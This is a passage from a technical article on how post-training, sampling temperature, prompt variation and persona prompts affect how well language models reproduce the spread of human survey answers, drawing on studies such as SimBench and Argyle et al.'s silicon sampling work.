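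The seven reward models also largely agreed on which groups they matched best, but this is weaker evidence of a shared political leaning than it seems. For example, people with incomes under $30,000 ranked well, and reward models that gave every answer a fairly similar score would match them well because this group's answers are so evenly divided.

In practice, equal rewards may not be enough to keep a split either. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to choose randomly between 1 and 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, but in a real run the model learns from small batches of its own answers. A chance surplus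 of 1s in one batch may grow in the next, although the experiment doesn't establish that mechanism.

Their remedy adjusts the rewards so that all good answers have the same probability at the optimum. This suits a task with several correct solutions. On the opinion question above, it would replace 55/45 with 50/50, which is wide but does not match the population's distribution of answers.

### A preference for typical text

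Raters may also break ties in a consistent direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and more readily believe what is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as true usefulness plus a bonus for text that the base model finds likely:

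$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\ln p_{\text{base}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise that does not depend on the answer. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally useful, their relative probabilities depend only on $p_{\text{base}}(y)^\gamma$. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so the bias sharpens the base model's distribution. This applies well to opinion questions with no correct answer.

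Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still gave higher helpfulness scores to the responses to which a base model assigned higher probability. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

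With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7. A 55/45 split becomes 79/21, and a 70/30 split becomes 99.7/0.3. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from the average per-token likelihood of full-length responses and from a rating scale whose units may not match those of a reward model. Nobody has fitted $\alpha$ to one-letter survey answers.

Sharpening of this kind should leave the base model's most likely answer unchanged. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, tested something close to this by asking models for a random whole number. Ansari computed the exact probability of each number, rather than sampling answers, for 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The task has no lettered options, so a preference for the letter A can't affect it. For numbers from 1 to 30, all 15 tuned models were further from an even distribution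 than their base models. This distance, measured as total variation, can be at most 0.967. It rose least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Google's gemma-3-4b, from 0.135 to 0.966. The tuned gemma-3-4b put practically all its probability on 17.

Only 3 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models kept the same favourite number. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, at 18 percent, but its tuned version gave 99 percent to 15 and almost nothing to 17. Sharpening alone would have kept 17 as the favourite. The prompts for the base and tuned models were formatted differently, and typicality bias could still operate after fine-tuning has moved the favourite. But typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, and part of the change must come from rewards or examples that favour particular answers.

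### How example answers narrow a model

Mistral-7B-v0.3's answers apparently narrowed without any reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave it and other models a stated distribution, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and asked for one draw at a time. After 200 calls, they measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target. Averaged over five targets, the distance was 0.20 for Mistral's base model and 0.45 for its instruction-tuned version. The penalty formula can't explain this increase, because the developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.

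Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so it also rewards a model for matching the range of answers in its data. But while pretraining text contains many people's replies to similar questions, a fine-tuning set often has only one approved reply for each prompt. If every example reply to a type of question takes the same position, the loss is lowest when the model always takes that position too.

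*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines how training data affects the diversity of answers in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers published versions from each training stage. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct version from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. For each of 15 tasks, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning, using the average distance between their numerical representations. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

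| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity retained | 38 | 34 |

Training on narrower examples was associated with a larger early loss of diversity. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and regained some diversity from the broader data. If anything, this makes the data's influence easier to see, since the same type of training first reduced diversity and then restored part of it.

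Versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity. Their rewards covered areas such as mathematics and code, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning on people's preferences would preserve as much. On grade-school maths problems, where the reward applied directly, Instruct lost diversity equal to 37 percent of the base model's in the last stage alone.

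Varied wording can hide a loss of varied meaning. In Think's short stories, the measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher reading free-text survey answers could easily mistake different phrasing for different opinions. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern contested values, Think's answers were 78 percent less diverse in meaning than the base model's, although they still contradicted one another fairly often. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether those contradictions reflected several points of view or incoherence.

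### Results by training stage

Jang and colleagues followed the same kind of sequence in OLMo-2, an earlier model family from the same developer. Their five targets were an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options. The average distance from the target rose at every stage:

| OLMo-2 stage | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
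| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

Random error from 200 draws would produce a distance of about 0.06 on the even five-way target, so these values are well above noise. Each stage starts from the previous stage's result, so the table shows where the error accumulates but not how much each method would cause alone.

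Jang and colleagues tested whether further training harms a model's random choices regardless of the text, and found that ordinary predictive training left the spread intact. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base as Qwen2.5 and is then trained on trillions more tokens that are not instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 reached 0.540.

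They also varied the amount of instruction tuning directly. Subtracting the base model's weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ from the tuned model's weights leaves the update $\tau$, and any fraction of it can go back in:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tau$$

This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one for typicality bias. The formula gives the base model when $\alpha$ is 0 and the tuned model when it is 1. At 1.25, it exaggerates the tuning beyond anything the developers released. Jang and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, so only the weights changed.

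| | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.236 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full instruction tuning | 0.198 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

This is the strongest causal evidence of the four experiments, because the distance grows with the size of the update and returns to the base model's value when the update is removed. With the prompt held fixed, tuned Qwen2.5 scored 0.459, against 0.540 in the main comparison, so the usual chat format may itself raise the score. All the paired comparisons used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The pattern also did not hold for every target. After tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's distance from the 70/30 target fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

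The evidence from free-text answers is less consistent about which training stage narrows the answers. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026, a preprint by a different Liu from *Speak vs. Know*) sampled ten answers to each factual question and counted how often all ten fell into one group of similar answers. The rate was 1.0 percent for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5 percent for the tuned version. In a series of smaller models built on Mistral-7B, it was 0 for the base model, 1.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 percent after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and supervised fine-tuning does not.

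The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Counting only complete unanimity misses partial narrowing, and even that count rose slightly during supervised fine-tuning. Average entropy per token fell from 1.175 to 1.055 during fine-tuning and then to 0.776 during DPO, so both stages narrowed the model, DPO more so. In a similar chain built on Llama, the rate after post-training was only 0.5 percent. Together with the two Olmo 3 versions, this suggests that the stage causing most of the loss depends on the training recipe.

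### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

A narrower distribution is an advantage when people mostly agree. SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, can be used to compare the gain on such questions with the loss on questions that divide people. It combines 20 datasets from surveys, economic games, moral dilemmas and psychological tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. In each test case, a model predicts how a group's answers divide. In 7,167 cases the group is a dataset's general population, and in another 6,343 it is defined by a trait such as age or religion.

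The score compares the model's distribution $Q$ with the human one $P$ and with an even split $U$:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction of the human answers scores 100, and a guess that spreads answers evenly across the options scores 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and GPT-4.1 scored 34.55. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning before the answer made almost no difference. The leading models date from the first half of 2025, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

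Predictions were less accurate for specific groups than for general populations. The largest drop was 9.91 points, for groups defined by how religious they are. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller on a typical survey.

To isolate the effect of tuning, they compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew (correlation −0.942) and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8. The human answers in Liu, Kaneko and Chu's World Values Survey data averaged 0.77, so a typical question in that data is close to the point where tuning stops helping.

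Hu and colleagues then used a statistical method called mediation analysis to separate the effect tuning had through the loss of entropy from its other effects. Tuning lowered scores by 1.74 points through the loss of entropy and raised them by 6.46 in other ways, for a net gain of 4.72. The researchers think the gain probably comes from better instruction following.

Hu and colleagues took option probabilities from the base models but had the tuned models write out percentages, because tuned models did much better that way. This gives each type of model its best method, but the comparison then combines a change in training with a change in measurement. Some of the 6.46 points may come from asking for percentages. But the loss on divided questions would probably have been larger if the tuned models had also supplied option probabilities, which tend to be narrower than the percentages they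 write out.

The scoring also favors even guesses on divided questions. Dividing by $TV(P,U)$ is impossible when people split evenly, so Hu and colleagues divide by its average over the whole dataset. An even guess still scores 0 on average, but its score varies by question. Suppose the average $TV(P,U)$ is 0.30. An even guess then scores 83 on a question where people split 30/25/25/20, and −140 on one where they split 97/1/1/1. A base model that always answered evenly would therefore score well on divided questions and badly on the others, and comparing any reasonably accurate tuned model with it would produce a downward slope. The slope in the data therefore doesn't by itself show that base models can predict how people divide.

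Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, gives some idea of how much the slope depends on narrowing. It scored 8.54 on SimBench and the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 16.56, both higher than the base model. Centaur kept more of the base model's spread and did relatively well on questions where people disagreed, while the ordinary version gained most where people agreed.

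### Whether base models hold the human spread

Even if post-training narrows the answers, the base model did not necessarily have the true human distribution. Base models do come close in some simple cases. When Ansari asked for a random number from 1 to 30, the answers from the base version of OLMo-2-7B were only 0.063 away from an even distribution.

Base models miss other targets by a wide margin. In Jang and colleagues' tests, all three base models failed to match either of the two uneven five-way distributions, with distances of 0.30 to 0.37, even though the prompt stated the exact percentages. Base models also favor some numbers over others. In Ansari's data, they typically chose the two end points, 1 and 30, about a third as often as the numbers in between. One base model gave only 34 percent of its probability to valid numbers, so the rest of its spread came from failing to answer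 in the right format.

Some of the diversity that tuning removes is not worth keeping, because it comes from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated correct from incorrect answers on tasks with a checkable result. On a set of short programming problems, the loss of diversity was only 38 percent as large when they counted only correct programs, so most of it came from incorrect ones. On a test of following precise instructions, the loss among correct answers was 83 percent as large. Opinion questions don't allow this check, because they have no correct answers.

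A base model's spread can also come from uncertainty about how the public divides on a question. If a 90/10 split and a 10/90 split are equally likely given its training data, its best prediction is 50/50, even though the public isn't evenly divided in either case. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found uniformly flat answers in base models, which fits this explanation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that answers can be more diverse than their target, depending on the model and the dataset.

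SimBench gives the most direct comparison with real human answers. Its best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.90, and the base version of Gemma-3-4B scored slightly worse than a guess split evenly across the possible answers. Tuning does not always improve the score. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B scored −21.36, which was worse than its base version. But among the larger models, the tuned versions predicted people's answers more accurately overall, even though their own answers had a narrower spread.

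## Repeated sampling and higher temperature

Users can't undo a finished model's post-training, but they can choose how many times to ask a question, how to word it and what temperature to use. Asking again is the simplest option, but each call starts from essentially the same scores and only the random draw changes. More calls therefore give a more precise estimate of the model's distribution, such as a 99/1 split between two answers, without widening it.

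### What repeated calls return

When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for the 70/30 split between A and B, it answered A in all 200 calls at temperature 1. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The instruction only changed which single option the model gave. In another test, they told the model to choose evenly between the answers 1 and 5 and never to answer 2, 3 or 4. It never gave a forbidden answer, but it gave the same permitted one in all 200 calls.

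Asking the model to supply its own randomness didn't help. In one version of the 70/30 test, gpt-4o had to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The numbers it wrote ran from 0.23 to 0.65, so the correct answer was A every time.

Opinion questions gave a similar result. Jang and colleagues paired 20 Pew questions with five personas each and made 50 calls for each of the 100 pairs. In 57 pairs all 50 answers were identical, and in 80 pairs one answer came up more than 90 percent of the time. The average normalized entropy within a pair was 0.09.

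Some newer models come closer to stated targets. On the 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer in 77 percent of calls, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. Across five targets, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for gpt-4o. The prompts in these tests included the target percentages, so the results don't show how much GPT-5.4's answers to Pew questions would vary.

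Even if a model produced a 70/30 split, its answers would not be a sample of people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), which compared how people and a model interpret words such as "only", describes variation across runs as noise around one fixed judgment. In a silicon sample, repeated calls for one persona give several answers for the same described person. These answers represent a population correctly only if the people who fit that description split in the same proportions.

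### The temperature a given split requires

With two options, the softmax function makes the odds between them depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \exp\!\left(\frac{z_A - z_B}{T}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the temperature gives

$$T = \frac{z_A - z_B}{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}$$

For a 70/30 split, the denominator is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, so a score gap of 14 requires a temperature of 16.5. Commercial services usually allow at most 2, and at that temperature the model would still give answer B only about once in 1,100 calls.

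Gaps of this size do occur. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 for gpt-4o on the 70/30 target. The gap was 6.5 without stated percentages, so asking for a split made the model's answer more lopsided. The table applies the formula to four of their targets. The last column shows the temperature at which the two highest-scoring options would have the requested ratio, assuming they are the right options in the right order.

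| Requested split | Score gap between top two options | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 14.75 | 17.4 |
| 50/30/20 | 3.75 | 7.3 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | over 16 | over 55 |
| 50/50, other three options forbidden | 9.21 | none |

No finite temperature gives the last target, an exactly even split, unless the scores are already equal, because $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. An infinite temperature would split the answers evenly, but it would also spread them over the forbidden options.

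No single temperature suits all questions either. A question with a score gap of 2 gives an 88/12 split at temperature 1. If people divide 80/20 on it, a temperature of 1.4 reproduces their split. A temperature of 16.5, which matches the human split on a question with a gap of 14, would turn this one into 53/47 and remove nearly all of the majority's lead.

The effect of temperature also varies between models. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) asked three models for word associations and counted the different answers to each cue word. People averaged 38.4. At temperature 2, Mistral averaged 33.8 and Llama 27.5, but Qwen only 2.6. A slightly higher temperature would probably raise Mistral above the human average but hardly affect Qwen.

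### What temperature cannot change

If one option scores higher than another, the odds of sampling it over the other stay above 1 at any temperature, so the ranking of the options never changes. When a model's most likely answer is one that only a minority of people choose, raising the temperature can therefore bring its distribution no closer to the human one than an even split.

Raising the temperature can correct a model's overconfidence, but it can't correct a wrong ranking of the answers. The model in the earlier example, with scores of 6.0, 2.1, 1.4 and −1.0, had shares of 97/2/1/0 at temperature 1. If the population divides 40/30/20/10, a temperature of 7 gives shares of 41/23/21/15 and cuts the total variation distance from 0.57 to 0.07. If the population instead divides 10/20/30/40, no temperature brings the distance below 0.20, which is the distance for an even split.

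A model draws from its whole vocabulary, so flattening the scores with a very high temperature also makes tokens outside the answer options more likely. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each score 30 points below the top answer. At temperature 1, they hardly ever appear. At 16.5, each is about a sixth as likely as the top answer, and fewer than one in 10,000 draws produces an answer letter. Even within the permitted range, very high settings could produce degenerate text in the pretests for *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026).

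### Results at ordinary settings

The evidence on moderate temperatures is mixed, and most of the effects are small. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, ran an early test with gpt-3.5-turbo. The model judged whether short texts were offensive or abusive, ten times each, and the researchers compared its answers with those of two to eight human annotators per text. They concluded that higher temperatures matched people better. But the gain depended on how much the annotators disagreed:

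| Dataset | Texts with full human agreement | Distance at T ≈ 0 | T = 0.8 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement | 42% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| HS-Brexit | 69% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The highest temperature helped most where people disagreed most, and it hurt where they nearly always agreed. One would expect this, because raising the temperature flattens the distribution of answers to every question alike. But with ten draws for each of 101 texts per dataset, differences this small could be partly due to chance.

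Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, gave Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, ten group personas and 193 World Values Survey questions. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced the average distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.235 to 0.213 and increased the normalized variance from 0.068 to 0.078. The model's answers still varied less than people's, and more of them matched none of the options at the higher temperature. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found almost no change in the mean or standard deviation of its survey indices across three temperatures, although individual simulated respondents' answers changed more.

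Raising the temperature succeeded more clearly in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulated a well-known laboratory experiment on how much stock people order. At low temperatures, the models' orders clustered on a few quantities, while people's orders covered a wide range with few gaps. Higher temperatures spread the models' orders out and brought them closer to the human distribution. A higher temperature can produce plausible orders because many quantities are close to the most likely one, whereas the next most likely answer to an opinion question may be the opposite view.

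Extra randomness can also damage other properties of a sample. The draws for different questions are independent, so they add variation without reproducing how one person's answers relate to each other. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), raising the temperature above the default moved the correlations between questionnaires further from those of humans in all three models.

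### Fitting a temperature to human answers

Researchers can avoid the service's limit, and the problem of stray tokens, by recording the option probabilities and flattening them afterwards:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Statisticians call this temperature scaling. They normally choose $T$ on one set of data and test it on another, as *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) describes.

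Meister and colleagues fitted a temperature to survey answers from named groups. For each combination of dataset and prompting method, they chose the value that minimized the total variation distance between the model's answer distribution and the human one. They used the same answers to fit the temperature and to test it.

| | Distance before scaling | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
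| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Even guess | 0.363 | – |

GPT-4's distance fell by half. An infinite temperature, which gives every option equal probability, would have lowered it from 0.550 to 0.363, so about two thirds of the improvement requires no information from the model. The remaining 0.09 comes from information in GPT-4's scores. The distance was lower still, at 0.229, when GPT-4 wrote its answers as percentages.

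Llama's result is harder to interpret. Its scaled answers were worse than an even guess, and on GlobalOpinionQA scaling raised its distance from 0.455 to 0.491. Neither could happen if the temperature minimised the reported distance for the same option probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the answers unchanged and a very high one brings them close to an even guess, so the best temperature must do at least as well as the better of the two. The search may have covered too narrow a range, or the fitted quantity may have differed from the reported one. Either way, Llama's 0.469 is weak evidence of what temperature scaling can achieve on that model.

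Testing on the fitted data is a fairly minor flaw, because a single temperature is unlikely to overfit a hundred questions. The more serious problem is that someone who runs a silicon sample instead of a survey has no human answers to fit the temperature to. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), which fitted temperatures to pupils' answers on test questions in the same way, describes its results as a best case for this reason. It also fitted each group of questions separately, because different pupils had answered each group.

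### Widening the answers without moving the mean

On an ordered scale, flattening also changes the average answer, usually pulling it toward the middle. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, correct for this by adding a second adjustment:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\exp(\beta r_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is the number assigned to option $k$, and $\beta$ tilts the distribution toward one end of the scale enough to restore its original mean. Suppose a model's shares on a four-point scale are 5/85/9/1 percent, with a mean of 2.06. A temperature of 3 alone moves the mean to 2.26. Adding the tilt changes the shares to 25/50/18/7, which returns the mean to 2.06 and leaves the variance at 0.70, up from 0.18 originally.

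Abels and colleagues tested this on World Values Survey questions from ten countries, with 12 recent models including GPT-5.4. For each question, they fitted the temperature using human answers to all the other questions. The calibrated variances were much closer to the human ones than before calibration, which suggests that a temperature fitted on some questions can work for others in the same survey. The method still requires human answers to the questions used for fitting, and the personas came from real respondents' survey answers.

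Keeping the mean is only an advantage if the model's mean is roughly right. A fixed mean also limits the variance. On a four-point scale, a distribution with mean $\mu$ can't have a variance above $(\mu-1)(4-\mu)$, which it reaches when every answer is 1 or 4. The 97/2/1/0 model has a mean of 1.04, which limits its variance to 0.12. The population that divides 40/30/20/10 has a variance of 1.00, so the model can't match that spread without changing its mean.

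Matching the mean and variance also does not fully determine the share of people who give each answer. A population with many people at both ends of the scale can have the same variance as one spread evenly across it. The calibration adds the same kind of spread to every persona, without evidence that people with each persona's values are divided to the same degree.

### Changing the prompt between calls

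Jang and colleagues had more success varying the prompt. In their standard silicon sample, gpt-4o answered 100 Pew questions as 100 different personas, with one call for each persona and question. In the varied version, each call used one of four orders of the answer options, one of three wordings of the question and one of three positions for the persona description, all chosen at random. The average distance from Pew's results fell from 0.46 to 0.36, or 21 percent, with no extra calls. In three small open models it fell by about a third.

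In a test on 13 of the questions, randomizing the option order alone produced 60 percent of the gain, randomizing the wording alone produced 56 percent, and doing both produced almost all of it. Changing only spaces, punctuation and an opening phrase produced 13 percent. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the distance by 0.016 on these questions, while the full set of prompt changes lowered it by 0.106.

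Shuffling the answer options may not add human variation. It can create spread that reflects only the model's sensitivity to layout, as with text-davinci-003's political orientation.

When Williams and colleagues reversed the answer scale for persona-prompted Phi-3, the average answer moved by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than the modest order effects usual in human surveys. Pooling equal numbers of answers from two answer orders whose means differ by $d$ adds $d^2/4$ to the variance, none of which comes from differences between people. For Phi-3, this artificial variance is at least 0.011 on average, slightly more than the variance the model gained when the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0.

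Jang and colleagues argue that the variation they added is more than noise, citing three results. Democratic and Republican personas gave significantly different answers on 33 of 50 questions with varied prompts, up from 27. The correlation between the personas' party gap and the one in Pew's data rose from 0.573 to 0.678 over 25 questions. In two open models, the pooled answers moved closer to the percentages the same model writes out, and ended nearer to them than to an even split.

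These results make purely random flattening unlikely, though some of the differences are small. The party gap was in the right direction on 19 of the 25 questions instead of 16. A plausible explanation is that a persona's second and third choices contain some information about the group, which a very peaked distribution hides. Varying the prompt makes those choices appear more often, much as a higher temperature does. Jang and colleagues found that the two methods reduced the distance by similar amounts per unit of added entropy, 0.27 for prompt variation and 0.21 for temperature. Random order also cancels any preference for a position in the list, so part of the improvement may come from removing a bias rather than adding disagreement.

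Each persona's description includes a party, so the party comparison measures differences between personas and can't show whether the new spread within a persona is right. Checking that would require comparing the spread of the model's answers for a persona with the spread among real respondents of the same race, sex, age, education, income and party.

Even the totals don't always improve with prompt variation. On eight two-option questions, it raised the distance from 0.150 to 0.222 for Qwen2.5-7B, left it nearly unchanged for Qwen3-8B and lowered it slightly for Llama-3.1-8B. An even guess is also hard to beat. It scored 0.363 on Meister and colleagues' questions, about the same as the 0.36 that gpt-4o reached with varied prompts, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and groups.

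Other researchers treat sensitivity to the prompt as an error to control, and on this view a wide spread of answers across prompts is a reason to trust the sample less. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, shuffles the answer options to detect and reduce position bias. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) finds that personas' answers shift systematically between prompts with the same meaning, and proposes a statistical test that remains valid when the wording changes.

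Randomizing the question order can also shift the totals too much for any gain in spread to justify. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gave Google's Gemini a media survey using 1,141 personas, first with the questions in a fixed order and then in a different random order for each persona. The share who used short-form video rose from 33.4 percent with the fixed order to 60.1 percent with random orders, and four of the other seven indicators also shifted significantly. The personas, wording and temperature were unchanged, so a researcher without human data could not tell which figure was closer to the truth.

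## Persona prompts and the variance they add

Repeated calls sample from the probabilities that a prompt produces, and a higher temperature flattens them. Adding a persona changes the prompt itself, so two personas can produce different probabilities for the same answer options. Some of the spread in a silicon sample then comes from differences between the people described, as it does in a human survey. That spread may still be the wrong size or reflect the wrong differences.

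### The original method

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling. They used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, and based their personas on real respondents to large US surveys. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each respondent from recorded attributes such as race, age, ideology and party. Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", which GPT-3 completed. The pooled answers of these simulated respondents formed the sample.

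Taking the attributes from a survey corrects for a known flaw in the training text, whose writers are not a cross-section of the public. Write $B$ for a backstory and $V$ for an answer. The share of the sample that gives answer $V$ is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)\,P_{\text{survey}}(B)$$

The correction takes the mix of people from the survey and the answers for each kind of person from the model. It works only if $P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)$ is right, including how much people who share a backstory disagree.

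Argyle and colleagues call the property that the model needs "algorithmic fidelity" and set four criteria for it. Readers must be unable to tell the model's text from human text, and they must be able to infer the backstory from the answer. The answer must follow naturally from the backstory, and the relationships among attitudes, attributes and behaviour must match those in human data. None of these criteria requires the right amount of disagreement among answers generated from the same backstory, although Argyle and colleagues also claim more broadly that GPT-3 can reproduce the answer distributions of many human subgroups.

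### The evidence for algorithmic fidelity

In one test, GPT-3 and real survey respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Argyle and colleagues hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 of these lists. The judges thought a person had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, while random guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time.

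In another test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and asked for the twelfth. They then measured the association between the twelfth answer and each of the others using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The values for GPT-3 and for people differed by only 0.026 on average. Positive and negative differences can cancel out in this average, but associations that were strong in the human data were generally strong in GPT-3's answers too.

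The best-known test was about votes in three presidential elections. The backstories included up to ten attributes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican vote, people (percent) | 40.4 | 47.7 | 41.2 |
| Republican vote, GPT-3 (percent) | 39.1 | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| Same vote as the matched person, everyone (percent) | 85 | 87 | 89 |
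| Strong partisans | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Independents | 59 | 62 | 53 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have learned how people voted in 2020 from election reports. Among independents, its agreement with the matched person was not much better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that these voters are hard for anyone to predict.

Argyle and colleagues calculated their agreement figures by counting every GPT-3 probability of a Republican vote above 0.50 as a Republican vote, rather than drawing a vote at random for each persona. This is a sensible way to predict a person's vote, but it removes all within-persona variance. If 100 people share a backstory, 60 of them vote Republican, and the model's probability is a perfect 0.60, the cutoff produces 100 Republican votes, which match 60 of the 100 people. Drawing each vote at random would, on average, keep the 60/40 split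 but match only 52 people ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$). High agreement with individuals is therefore no evidence of the right spread, and a method can improve one while worsening the other.

The vote is also an unusually easy test, because the backstories include party and ideology, which predict most people's votes. Most attitudes are much harder to predict from a profile. For 2016, 87 percent agreement on a nearly even vote corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74, so GPT-3's predictions account for roughly 55 percent of the variance in the human votes. When attributes explain that much, a model can reproduce none of the disagreement among people who share a profile and still come close to the human distribution.

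Argyle and colleagues do not claim to simulate particular individuals. They recommend silicon samples mainly for trying out question wordings and hypotheses before a human study, and their word-list test cost $29. Their results also come from a base model, without the post-training that narrows the answers of later models. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) revisits their work on associations and identifies four decisions that could change how well the results match human data: the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail and the way of sampling the answer scale.

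### Good averages with too little variance

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, repeated the exercise with ChatGPT, an instruction-tuned model. They prompted it to adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a feeling thermometer, a scale for how warmly a person feels toward a group. According to the abstract, the average ratings were close to those in the ANES of 2016 to 2020. But the ratings varied too little, and they changed with the prompt's wording and the date of the request, according to Suchecki and Florès. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, cite the study as a case in which persona prompts failed to recover known regression coefficients.

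These are different faults. A regression coefficient $b$ describes how much the average answer changes with an attribute $X$, such as age. Its standard error, which measures how precisely the data determine it, is approximately

$$SE(b) \approx \frac{\sigma}{s_X\sqrt{n}}$$

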